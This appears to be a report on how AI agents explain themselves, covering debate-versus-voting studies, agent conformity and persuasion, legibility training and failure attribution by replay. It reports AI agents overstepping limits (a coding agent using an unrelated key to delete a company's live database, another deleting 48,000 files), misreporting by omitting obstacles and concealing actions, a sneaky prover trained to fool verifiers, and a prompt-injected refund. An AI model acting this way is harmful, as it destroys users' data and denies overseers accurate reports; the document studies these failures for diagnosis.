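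These gains are probably overstated. AXIS writes a new explanation after every round, and Gyevnár and colleagues reported the one the judge scored highest for correctness and satisfaction, while the comparison model had only one attempt. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 22 questions, which would mean that each improvement in predicting the destination was a difference of three to five questions. No people took part in the scoring.

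AXIS is also limited by the model that chooses its experiments. In scenes where another driver behaved irrationally, the models never tested irrational behavior, so their explanations left it out. They also had trouble with vehicles hidden from view. In one round, Llama removed an irrelevant vehicle and based its whole explanation on the result, without using its earlier results.

Still, an AXIS explanation is based on what the cars did when something changed, and its author has no stake in the outcome. But the method needs a simulator that can predict how every agent would react. A planning program is easy to rerun, while agents built on language models would need many runs of each changed scenario. In the negotiation over the $50 offer, someone would have to give the buying agent a larger budget and count how often it still refused. The buyer's company could do that, but the supplier couldn't,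 even though it has more reason to doubt the explanation.

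## Do explanations help the agents that receive them?

The sales agent had good reason to doubt what the buying agent said about its budget, because their companies wanted different prices. Most experiments on agents that receive explanations avoid this conflict by having every agent try to answer the same question correctly. Even then, agents that read one another's reasons have mostly done no better than agents that answered separately and voted.

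### How a debate runs

In multi-agent debate, several agents, often copies of one model, work on the same question:

1. Each agent answers alone and writes out its reasoning.
2. Each agent receives the others' answers and reasoning, with a request to treat them as advice and give an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

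*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced a method of this kind and reported that it beat single models on six tasks testing reasoning and factual knowledge. But a debating group has other advantages over a single model, because it produces more answers, takes a vote, and lets every agent try again. The agents also see one another's answers, which could sway them even without reasons. To find out whether the reasons help, researchers have to hold these other factors constant.

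### Voting without talking

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared five debating agents with five agents that voted on their first answers. The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five agents, two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
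| Five agents, five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The whole gain here comes from voting, and longer debates did worse. Qwen's results depend heavily on one set of arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, the two methods did equally well.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which agents treat one another's answers as votes. Let a be the weight an agent puts on the correct answer and b the weight it puts on all the wrong ones. If it reads n answers and c of them are correct, then

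new belief in the correct answer = (a + c) / (a + b + n)

Suppose a is 3 and b is 2, so the agent's belief is 0.6. If the whole group shares this belief, then on average three of the five answers the agent reads will be correct, and its new belief will be (3 + 3) / (5 + 5), which is again 0.6. A particular debate may drift towards the truth or away from it, but the expected belief stays the same, so the process is a martingale.

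The formula uses only counts of the agents' answers, so it can't prove that their arguments are useless. If good arguments for right answers persuaded agents more often than bad arguments for wrong ones, average accuracy would rise from round to round. Choi and colleagues found that it stayed roughly flat, so the better arguments had no clear advantage in these debates.

Debate beat voting when the researchers froze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct. Qwen's average then reached 82.9% after five rounds. This method requires knowing the correct answer in advance. Versions that used the majority's answer instead improved on ordinary debate, but their averages stayed below that of a plain vote.

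Later studies found similar results. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a test of 23 models, debate raised accuracy by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points over a single agent on three of the four tasks. The advantage disappeared against a vote over nine independent answers from the same model, which matched the debate's budget of three agents and three rounds. In the worst case in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Ministral-3-8B solved 20.7% of a set of hard arithmetic problems after debating, compared with 24.7% in a single attempt and 48.3% after revising its answers alone.

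### Answers with and without reasons

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated the effect of seeing other agents' reasoning from the effect of seeing their answers. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions, starting from its own first answer each time: reconsidering alone, seeing the others' answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

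| Condition | Accuracy of each agent on disputed questions | Accuracy of the group's vote on all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Seeing answers | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasons | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Exchanging reasons made individual agents slightly more accurate, but the group was exactly as accurate when its members reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, exchanging reasons corrected 107 group answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in group accuracy is −0.59 to +0.59 percentage points, so if the experiment missed a benefit, it is probably small.

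Seeing other agents' reasons changed agents' answers, but it made correct answers wrong about as often as it made wrong answers correct. In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only the others' answers, but adopted another agent's answer once it saw the reasons. Of these changes, 146 corrected a wrong answer, 166 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another.

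The experiment by Hao and colleagues used one older model and a single round of exchange. Agents changed 37% of their answers on disputed questions even when they received no information from others. Without that condition, many of these changes would have looked like effects of debate.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examines when an agent changes its mind. The researchers made agents answer right after reading another agent's message, before writing any reasoning of their own. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the changes that followed a debate message were already in place at this point, compared with 22.3% when the agent was only reflecting on its own answer. The reasoning an agent then writes in support of the other's argument therefore often can't be what changed its answer.

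The format of a debate may be part of the problem, because agents receive each other's answers but don't have to respond to any particular claim. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) required each agent to support, rebut, refine or question another's current reasoning. The recipient then decided whether to revise. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, this raised the accuracy of the majority vote by an average of 3.5 points over standard debate on three sets of difficult questions. This is the best evidence in this section that the content of an exchange can help, although standard debate is easier to beat than a vote without debate that used as much compute.

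### Wrong answers with good arguments

An explanation can harm the agent that receives it by making a wrong answer more convincing. Hao and colleagues tested this by giving an agent a correct earlier answer and a message from one other agent that favoured a wrong answer. They kept the wrong answer the same and varied the text that came with it. The table shows how often the agent adopted the wrong answer.

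| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A statement that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that didn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The researchers chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary debate would produce. The differences between rows are more informative. Adding a plausible argument to the bare answer increased its effect by 17 to 31 points in all three models. Adding general text made GPT-4o easier to mislead but DeepSeek harder to mislead, which suggests that some models respond to an argument's content. The longer messages may also have been more effective partly because of their length.

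In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked seven models exam questions and challenged every correct answer with a coherent argument for a wrong one. The argument's length alone seemed to matter little. On average, models abandoned 48.4% of their correct answers after a one-sentence argument and 50.2% after a ten-sentence argument. Rates varied far more between models, from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B and 23.4% for GPT-5.1 to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models couldn't reason before answering, and some would have changed a few answers if simply asked again.

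Similar losses occur when agents act as judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of Qwen3-4B debated whether solutions were correct. When they disagreed at first, the others used wrong arguments to persuade the agent with the correct verdict in 35% to 40% of cases. Overall accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.0%, because in most debates the agents agreed at the start and still agreed at the end.

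### Majorities and repetition

An agent may follow the majority regardless of the majority's reasons. Hao and colleagues controlled how many of four other agents gave the correct answer. The receiving agent was right 5.6% of the time when none of them did. One correct agent raised this to only 14.0%, while two raised it to 61.2% and three to 89.2%.

Agreement is also a poor sign of accuracy when agents can see one another's messages. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), showing agents the messages raised the share of groups that reached full consensus from 31% to 87% when a model ran in ordinary chat mode, and from 91% to 100% when it ran in reasoning mode. In reasoning mode, every consensus reached without the messages was correct, but 11.7% of those reached with them were wrong.

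Some of this apparent deference to other agents occurs even when there are no other agents. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small models a question, inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. They varied the apparent source of those lines.

| Text inserted between the two answers | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
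| The wrong answer, from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer, from a panel of experts | 79.4% |
| The wrong answer, from a "retrieved reference" | 80.4% |

The assertion itself accounted for most of the effect, and attributing it to a speaker added at most 13 points. The effect nearly vanished when the lines named an option that didn't exist, so the models weren't copying whatever they were shown. Hu and Qu also found that repeating one statement could be more persuasive than attributing it to several different speakers.

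Hu and Qu's results suggest that when agents pass work along, each step could make an opinion more persuasive even if no agent adds evidence. Suppose the research agent remarks that a supplier seems a poor choice, the analyst agent includes the remark in its summary, and a third agent receives both documents. The third agent reads the same opinion twice, apparently from two sources, and the second time it looks like a finding. If the summary then enters a database, a later agent may retrieve it as a reference. Hu and Qu tested only single prompts, so their figures don't measure how quickly an error would gain authority in a working chain of agents.

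Reasoning before answering gives models some protection against following a wrong majority. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models followed a wrong majority 13.3% of the time when they answered immediately and 6.7% when they reasoned first. When the prompt described the majority as belonging to the model's own group, the rate for immediate answers rose to 16.7%, but the rise with reasoning was too small to distinguish from chance.

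### The same error under different labels

Chat software labels each piece of text a model reads, for example as the user's message, a tool's result or the model's own thought. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether these labels affect how a model treats an error. They planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and kept the cases where the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to check its work. In some runs they also repeated the false step, word for word, as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory.

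Models were far more likely to point out an error when it was also presented as coming from outside their own thoughts. Qwen2.5-72B pointed out the error in 16.7% of arithmetic problems when it appeared only in the model's thoughts, and in 70.0% when it also appeared as a memory. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 0% to 86.7%. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one outside label raised the rate significantly, with gains of 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the error within the model's thoughts raised the rate by only 6.7 points, so repetition doesn't explain the effect.

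The measure was whether the model named the error, but models often worked out the right answer without mentioning it, so the labels had little effect on final answers. Each combination had at most 30 problems, all selected because the model had missed the error at first.

Nikeghbal and colleagues found a matching pattern in persuasion. When they told a model that it had written the opposing argument in an earlier session, it gave up correct answers more often, by an average of 7.1 points. These results favour having a separate agent review work, since the reviewer would receive the reasoning as outside text. But none of Chen and colleagues' labels named another agent, and stronger models may not need a separate reviewer. In one comparison in *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models corrected every wrong answer whether the prompt attributed the answer to them or to another source.

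Chen and colleagues also tried to get models to accept false claims. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false step from its own thoughts about 83% of the time, but models adopted one labeled as coming from outside at most 3.3% of the time. The second result seems to contradict Hu and Qu, whose models accepted a "retrieved reference" in 80.4% of cases. Differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Hu and Qu used models with at most 9 billion parameters, repeated the claim six times and took an immediate answer. Chen and colleagues used models with at least 70 billion parameters, let them work through the problem before answering, and asked them to check.

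That resistance is easy to remove. When Chen and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to treat its memory as true and not verify it, adoption of the false claim rose from 3.3% to 70%. A designer who tries to save time by telling an agent to trust the agents it works with could have the same effect.

### Training explanations that a weaker reader can check

If receivers are easily misled, developers could train senders to write explanations in which errors are easier to spot. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. The prover has two roles, and each participant gets a different reward:

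- The verifier does well if it scores correct solutions above incorrect ones.
- The helpful prover does well if its solution is correct and convinces the verifier.
- The sneaky prover does well if its solution is incorrect and convinces the verifier.

Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, minus its average score for similar attempts. In the most successful version, the prover's reward was

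v, if v is above 0 and the solution suits the prover's role

−v, if v is above 0 and the solution doesn't suit the role

−1, if v is 0 or below

The helpful role calls for a correct solution, and the sneaky role calls for an incorrect one. In each round, a new verifier trains on solutions from earlier provers, including the sneaky ones, and the prover then trains against that verifier. The verifier gets harder to fool, so the helpful prover has to make its solutions easier to distinguish from convincing incorrect ones.

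Kirchner and colleagues compared this game with rewarding the prover only for correct answers. Rewarding only correctness produced the highest accuracy, but the solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. With the game, people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds, although only small language models, not people, had been used to train it to be clear. People got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but that part of the study was a pilot with design flaws.

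Training the model to be clear made it less accurate, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. The method also needed a suitable gap in ability between the prover and the verifier. Training became unstable when the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

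Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to solve problems, and a translator learns to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the older method. They used small models and didn't test whether people found the results easier to check.

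These methods train justifications, not faithful self-explanations. A translator's text isn't even by the model that solved the problem.

More capable models don't automatically write more useful reasoning for weaker ones. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models progressively longer portions of the reasoning of 12 larger models and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. The larger models' accuracy correlated weakly and negatively with how much they helped (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate and ranked first, so a model can be both accurate and useful. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) supports this. It reports that rewarding models for reasoning that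 affects the answer and leads a separate verifier to the same answer improved both qualities without reducing accuracy.

### Reasons a receiver can check and reasons it can't

If the analyst agent tells a third agent that it rejected a supplier because 14 of 60 deliveries came late, the third agent can count the late deliveries in the delivery record. It has no such record to check if the analyst agent instead says that it considered the case impartially.

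A checkable reason helps only if the receiver checks it. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) builds this into its debate instructions. An agent must rework the key steps before reading the others' responses, and may then consider an objection only if it identifies a specific number, formula or factual claim that is wrong. Requiring specific objections would not be enough, because specific wrong arguments were the most persuasive kind in Hao and colleagues' experiment, so the agent also has to redo the disputed step. The "retrieved reference" in Hu and Qu's experiment looked checkable, but the prompt contained only the assertion.

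General caution is a poor substitute for the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Hao and colleagues prompted the agents most likely to adopt another's answer to think independently. These agents then adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The researchers conclude that debate is easiest to defend where someone can check the quality of the answers.

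An agent's claims about itself are much less useful to the agent that receives them. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had models including GPT-5.6 debate political and social questions and report how far they agreed with each argument. When told to be friendly, the models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group, compared with 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet by the end of a debate, models had kept their original answer in at least 92% of cases. A model that reads "I strongly agree" may learn more about the other model's instructions than about the other model's position. Hu and Qu likewise found that when repeated assertions changed a model's answer, its explanation rarely mentioned the assertions.

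None of these experiments tested how an agent responds to another agent's claim about its own motives, such as the buying agent's claim that it refused $50 a unit because of its budget. Even a document proving that the budget is small wouldn't show that it caused the refusal, because the agent might have refused at any budget. The sales agent can't rerun the buying agent with a different budget, but it can change its own offer. If it keeps the price but lets the buyer pay half next year, a buyer with too little money this year has a reason to accept. A second refusal would suggest that the budget was not the whole reason, though the buyer may also be short of money next year.

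## When a system of agents fails, can the agents say why?

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked it to explain, it wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was the coding assistant Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, it had a problem with its login credentials. It then found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Deleting the volume, which held the live database, also deleted the backups.

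Crane first reported that the company had fallen back on a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later told Live Science that it had restored the data, and Tom's Hardware reported that the recovery was apparently complete and that Railway had tightened its rules on deletion. Crane wrote that the deletion had erased the backups, but Railway said that it keeps separate backups for disasters.

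### What the trace can confirm

Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* quotes the agent's reply at length. The agent's statements about what happened need different evidence from its statements about why it happened.

| What the agent wrote | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| It ran a destructive command that nobody had asked for | The command in the trace, and the user's messages |
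| It didn't check whether the test and live environments shared the volume | The absence of such a check before the deletion |
| It didn't read Railway's documentation | The absence of those pages from its tool results |
| It had a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code | The text of its instructions |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment | Nothing in the trace, unless it wrote this down before acting |
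| It deleted the volume to fix the credential problem | Reruns with and without the credential problem |

Someone with the full trace could check in minutes what the agent ran, what it looked up and which rules it had. The trace can also show that the agent acted without checking the volume's scope. It is harder to confirm that the agent guessed, because it may have produced the command without representing the scope at all. Even if it did guess, the guess caused the deletion only if the agent would not have run the command had it known the volume was shared.

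In the passage, the agent called deleting a database volume the most irreversible action possible, but Railway later reversed the deletion. The agent also dwelt on its failings and gave no weight to other conditions that the loss depended on. According to Crane, the key allowed deletions, Railway asked for no confirmation, and the backups were too close to the data. Gizmodo's writer thought such a forceful confession would be a reason to suspect that the user had made the mistake.

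Such apologies are not rare. Fadilpašić (September 2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

### Obstacles missing from the report

When Crane asked, the PocketOS agent described what it had done. Agents also report on their work unprompted, and they can leave out what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says that the two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions.

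An omission like this can do more harm when the reader is another agent. Suppose the research agent can't open a supplier's delivery record and sends its notes without mentioning the problem. The analyst agent sees no late deliveries in the notes and keeps the supplier. If the purchasing manager later asks why, the analyst agent can truthfully answer that the notes mentioned no late deliveries. Its explanation may be faithful, but the manager would still have to look at the research agent's trace to find the failed attempt to open the record.

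So far, traces have remained usable for this purpose even when agents misbehaved. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and took steps to conceal something, and in 5 the concealment could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR, which evaluates AI systems, relied largely on incidents that companies had chosen to publish, so it can't rule out worse ones.

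### Which step caused the failure?

Even with a complete trace, someone has to work out which of its many steps mattered. Researchers call this failure attribution. Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, set the usual definition. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

t* = the smallest t for which the run fails, but the run with step t corrected succeeds

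This definition of fault is counterfactual, but nobody reran the agents to apply it. Instead, human experts read the logs of 184 failed runs and named the agent and the step at fault. Language models then judged the same logs, and their highest rates of agreement with the experts were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

Newer judges do better, though results depend heavily on the model and method. *AgenTracer* reports that strong reasoning models generally scored below 10%. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), one method with GPT-5 as the judge found the labelled step in about 49% of runs from automatically designed systems.

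These judges are outsiders reading a log. An agent explaining a failure afterward has much the same task. It may have some privileged access to its own part in the failure, but it may also have less of the log, because agents in these systems often see only the messages sent to them.

A failure can have more than one reasonable explanation. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Yeonjun In, Sungchul Kim and colleagues had three experts independently examine every step of 289 runs. For each step they thought had led to the failure, the experts explained why and described what the agent should have done. They disagreed about which steps were to blame in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and blames the step where they start writing code. Another accepts starting with code and blames a different step.

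Such experts may agree about the causes but disagree about how the agents should have worked. For example, if either a web search or better code would have found the answer, correcting either step would have made the run succeed. Under the Who&When definition, the earlier step counts as the error, but the later one may be easier to fix.

In and colleagues find that language models, when sampled several times, identify many of the experts' different attributions. They conclude that earlier benchmarks understated models' ability by accepting only one answer. This is a fair criticism of the scoring, but a model may agree with an expert because both read logs the same way, and neither the model nor the expert has tested whether the step they blame affected the outcome.

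### Failures made to order

*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) creates failures with known causes by replaying successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and introducing an error there. It keeps only the cases where the error turned success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. The result is 12,326 failed runs from 15 kinds of agent system, each with a known agent, step and type of error.

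In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested how well language models could identify the faulty step in 311 runs of an agent doing household tasks in a text game. Each run has 30 steps. In one run, the agent says that a book is ready to put away, although an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book. GPT-4.1 identified the faulty step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and OpenAI's o3 in 56.3%.

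A much simpler program scored 100%. It looked at the wording of each step on its own and chose the step most like the faulty ones in its training examples. The planted errors had left recognisable traces in the wording. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error, so always choosing the last step with reasoning would have been right 99.7% of the time.

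Models trained on the benchmark's labels learned to depend on that gap. Four judges made from small Qwen models scored at least 99.7%, but the judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9 points. A company that chose a judge by its benchmark score would therefore have chosen one of the worst for real failures.

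Another benchmark mixes planted errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. A program that read only the words of the current step found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Xu and Gao caution that the planted and natural errors also came largely from different kinds of task. Still, success on planted errors is doubtful evidence of success on natural ones.

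Giving the judge tools may help more than training it on labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that can run code and tests while it investigates a failed software task. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the judge's agreement with human labels was 0.833, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.929 between the human annotators. But the labels concern the kind of fault, such as whether the agent or the task itself was defective, and this is easier to determine than which step was decisive.

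### Replaying a failed run

The alternative to judging a log is to go back and change something. A replay has five steps:

1. Record the run, including every message, tool result and change to files or data.
2. Restore the system to its state just before the step in question.
3. Change one thing, such as an agent's action, a message or a tool's result.
4. Let the agents continue from there many times.
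5. Compare how often the run fails with the change and without it.

The last step uses the same difference in rates that the purchasing manager calculated for the supplier notes. A replay can also start in the middle of a run, so everything before the changed step stays as it was.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used this method to check the judges. They gave a coding agent, built on Qwen3.6-27B, real software bugs to fix. They then restarted its failed runs at intermediate steps, without changing anything, to measure the chance of success from each point:

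V(t) = P(success | everything up to step t)

If V, the chance of success, is 0.6 before an agent's step and 0.1 after it, the step lowered V by 0.5. V must be zero at the end of a failed run. In some runs V drops sharply at a single step, while in others it falls gradually over several, so no single step deserves most of the blame.

The researchers measured these curves for 47 failed runs, using an average of 331 restarts per run. They asked GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3 to name the first mistake in each run. Of the 188 answers, only 7 placed the mistake at the biggest drop in V. Another 67 placed it earlier, 45 placed it later, and 43 placed it so late that the run was already almost certainly lost. The remaining 26 answers were that the agent had made no mistake. The two GPT-6 models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

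A human software engineer rarely picked the biggest drop either. Of the engineer's 23 labels, 2 fell there.

The figure of 7 in 188 is less precise than it looks, because the researchers confirmed the location of the biggest drop with at least 32 restarts on each side in only 13 of the 47 runs. Their direct test of the labels avoids that problem. They restarted the agent at least 16 times just before and just after 95 of the labelled steps. The measured chance of success didn't fall at 64 of those steps, and it fell by 0.2 or more at only 4. Sixteen restarts can miss a moderate drop at any one step, but large drops would have shown up more often if the judges had been finding them.

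However, a judge can name a step that lowers V little or not at all and still be right under the Who&When definition. Suppose an agent reaches a point where it opens the wrong file 90% of the time, and that it always fails with the wrong file and always succeeds with the right one (invented numbers). Its chance of success is 0.1 before it opens a file, so opening the wrong one lowers V by only 0.1. The drop is small because it measures how much worse the step was than what this agent usually does. The step still meets the Who&When definition, which depends on what a correct step would have achieved, because opening the right file would have turned certain failure into certain success.

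Shen and colleagues chose their measure to determine when a control program should abandon a run and start again. In their calculations, restarting at the point the curves indicated raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the point a judge labeled lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. Measuring a curve takes far more work than rerunning the task, so the result is mainly useful as a warning against acting on the labels.

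### Decisions that come before the damage

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source tool of the same name that lets an investigator sample an agent's action again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. In the paper's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issues the refund does the damage, but it only carries out the decision made in the step before.

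When an agent draws a step again, it also repeats every later step, so a change in the outcome may come from one of those instead. Suppose a run has three steps and only the middle one affects the outcome. If the agent redoes the first step, it also redoes the middle one and may get it right this time, so the first step will appear to matter. Shah's tool therefore looks for the latest step at which a new draw still changes the failure rate by more than chance would explain. Here, redoing the third step would make no difference, so the tool would choose the middle one.

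### Dividing the blame between two agents

A rule that selects one step can't describe a failure that needed two mistakes. Suppose the research agent miscopies a delivery figure, the analyst agent doesn't check it against the record, and the company drops a good supplier. Either agent could have prevented this. Suppose also that when the agents repeat the work, the research agent miscopies the figure 20% of the time and the analyst agent independently skips the check 50% of the time.

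An investigator can hold either mistake fixed and let the other agent act afresh:

| Mistakes held fixed | Chance of dropping the supplier |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 |
| The wrong figure | 0.50 |
| The skipped check | 0.20 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Letting only the research agent try again lowers the chance of failure from 1.00 to 0.20, and letting only the analyst agent try again lowers it from 1.00 to 0.50. These reductions of 0.80 and 0.50 add up to 1.30, but letting both agents try again lowers the chance by only 0.90. The sum is larger because adding the reductions counts some prevented failures twice.

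The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this. It averages the difference that each mistake makes when it is added first and when it is added second:

research agent: ½ × [(0.50 − 0.10) + (1.00 − 0.20)] = 0.60

analyst agent: ½ × [(0.20 − 0.10) + (1.00 − 0.50)] = 0.30

The shares now add up to 0.90. The research agent's share is twice as large because its mistake was the more unusual one.

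Shah tested the method on an artificial case with a known answer, in which two steps were equally responsible and a third was irrelevant. The correct share of responsibility was 0.455 for each of the two steps, and the method estimated 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for the third. Shah has so far validated the method only on artificial cases. It also doesn't handle real tools with lasting effects, such as one that pays a refund. Long runs take a lot of computation too. Thirty steps can combine in more than a billion ways, so the method has to estimate the shares from a sample.

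Shapley values calculated this way have the same limitation as V. If the analyst agent never checked any figure, redoing its step would change nothing, so its share of the blame would be zero and the research agent's would be 0.80. But the company could have prevented the failure by making the analyst agent check the figures. To discover that, the investigator would have to force the check instead of letting the agent act as it usually does. An engineer looking for a repair should therefore test the repair itself rather than rely on the shares of blame.

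### A proposed standard of evidence

Most published explanations of agent failures rest on logs alone. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose a stricter standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused its behavior. They say researchers should either restore a working state from the middle of the run, change only the part of the history that the explanation names, and let the same agent continue, or use a method that others have validated against such experiments.

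Logs can mislead. In one collection of attacks on AI agents, the harmful text had reached the agent through a response from an online service in 84.9% of the cases where an attack led to an unsafe action. But 84.6% of the classifiable tasks delivered the attack that way, so the figure mostly reflects how the designers built the collection and is weak evidence that service responses are especially dangerous.

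Applied to the supplier notes, the changes that Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend would be:

- correcting an error in the notes;
- presenting the same remark as coming from a different source;
- replacing part of the notes with neutral text of the same length;
- adding an error to notes that had none.

Researchers have already used all of these, some with large effects. In a study of agents playing a repeated social dilemma, Liu and colleagues replaced most of an 80-round history with invented records of cooperation, and one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. In another experiment, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from a correct version of the program, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. An agent that started with damaged code might have blamed its own last step for a failure.

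Some changes create a situation that could never have occurred. If the analyst agent has already told the supplier that it has been rejected, correcting the notes leaves the agent with correct notes and a rejection it can't explain. The investigator then has to go back to a point before the mistake or correct its consequences too.

### When a perfect copy behaves differently

Replay also depends on restoring the right state, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that restoration can fail without anyone noticing. In their test environment, tool calls failed at random 5% or 20% of the time, and a fixed program replaced the language model. They saved snapshots of 24 states, restored each one and compared what happened next with the original run.

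The restored data matched exactly, and five copies of the same snapshot always behaved identically. Yet the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and 20 of the 24 at the higher one. The environment used the next number from a random stream to determine whether each tool call failed. The snapshots didn't record the original run's position in that stream, so the copies all started from the same wrong position. Saving and restoring the position as well made all 24 states match the original.

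An engineer who compared the copies only with one another would have concluded that the replay was accurate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to compare an unedited replay with the original run and publish how often the two agree. They found no earlier work on agents that reports this figure in the form they need.

In this experiment the differences never changed the final result, because the program repeated each failed call until it worked. A language model might respond to a failed call by trying something else, so the effect on real agents could be larger, but the experiment did not measure this.

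Exact replay may also be impossible when another company runs the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical random seeds to one such service, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Without exact replay, an investigator can still compare failure rates over many runs, but can't tell how a particular run would have ended if only one factor had been different.

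### Using the agent's account as a lead

An agent's own account can reduce the number of restarts these experiments need by suggesting which step to test first. Shen and colleagues needed 331 restarts on average for a full curve and 32 to test one named step. If the account is wrong, the investigator has used 32 restarts and can test the next idea.

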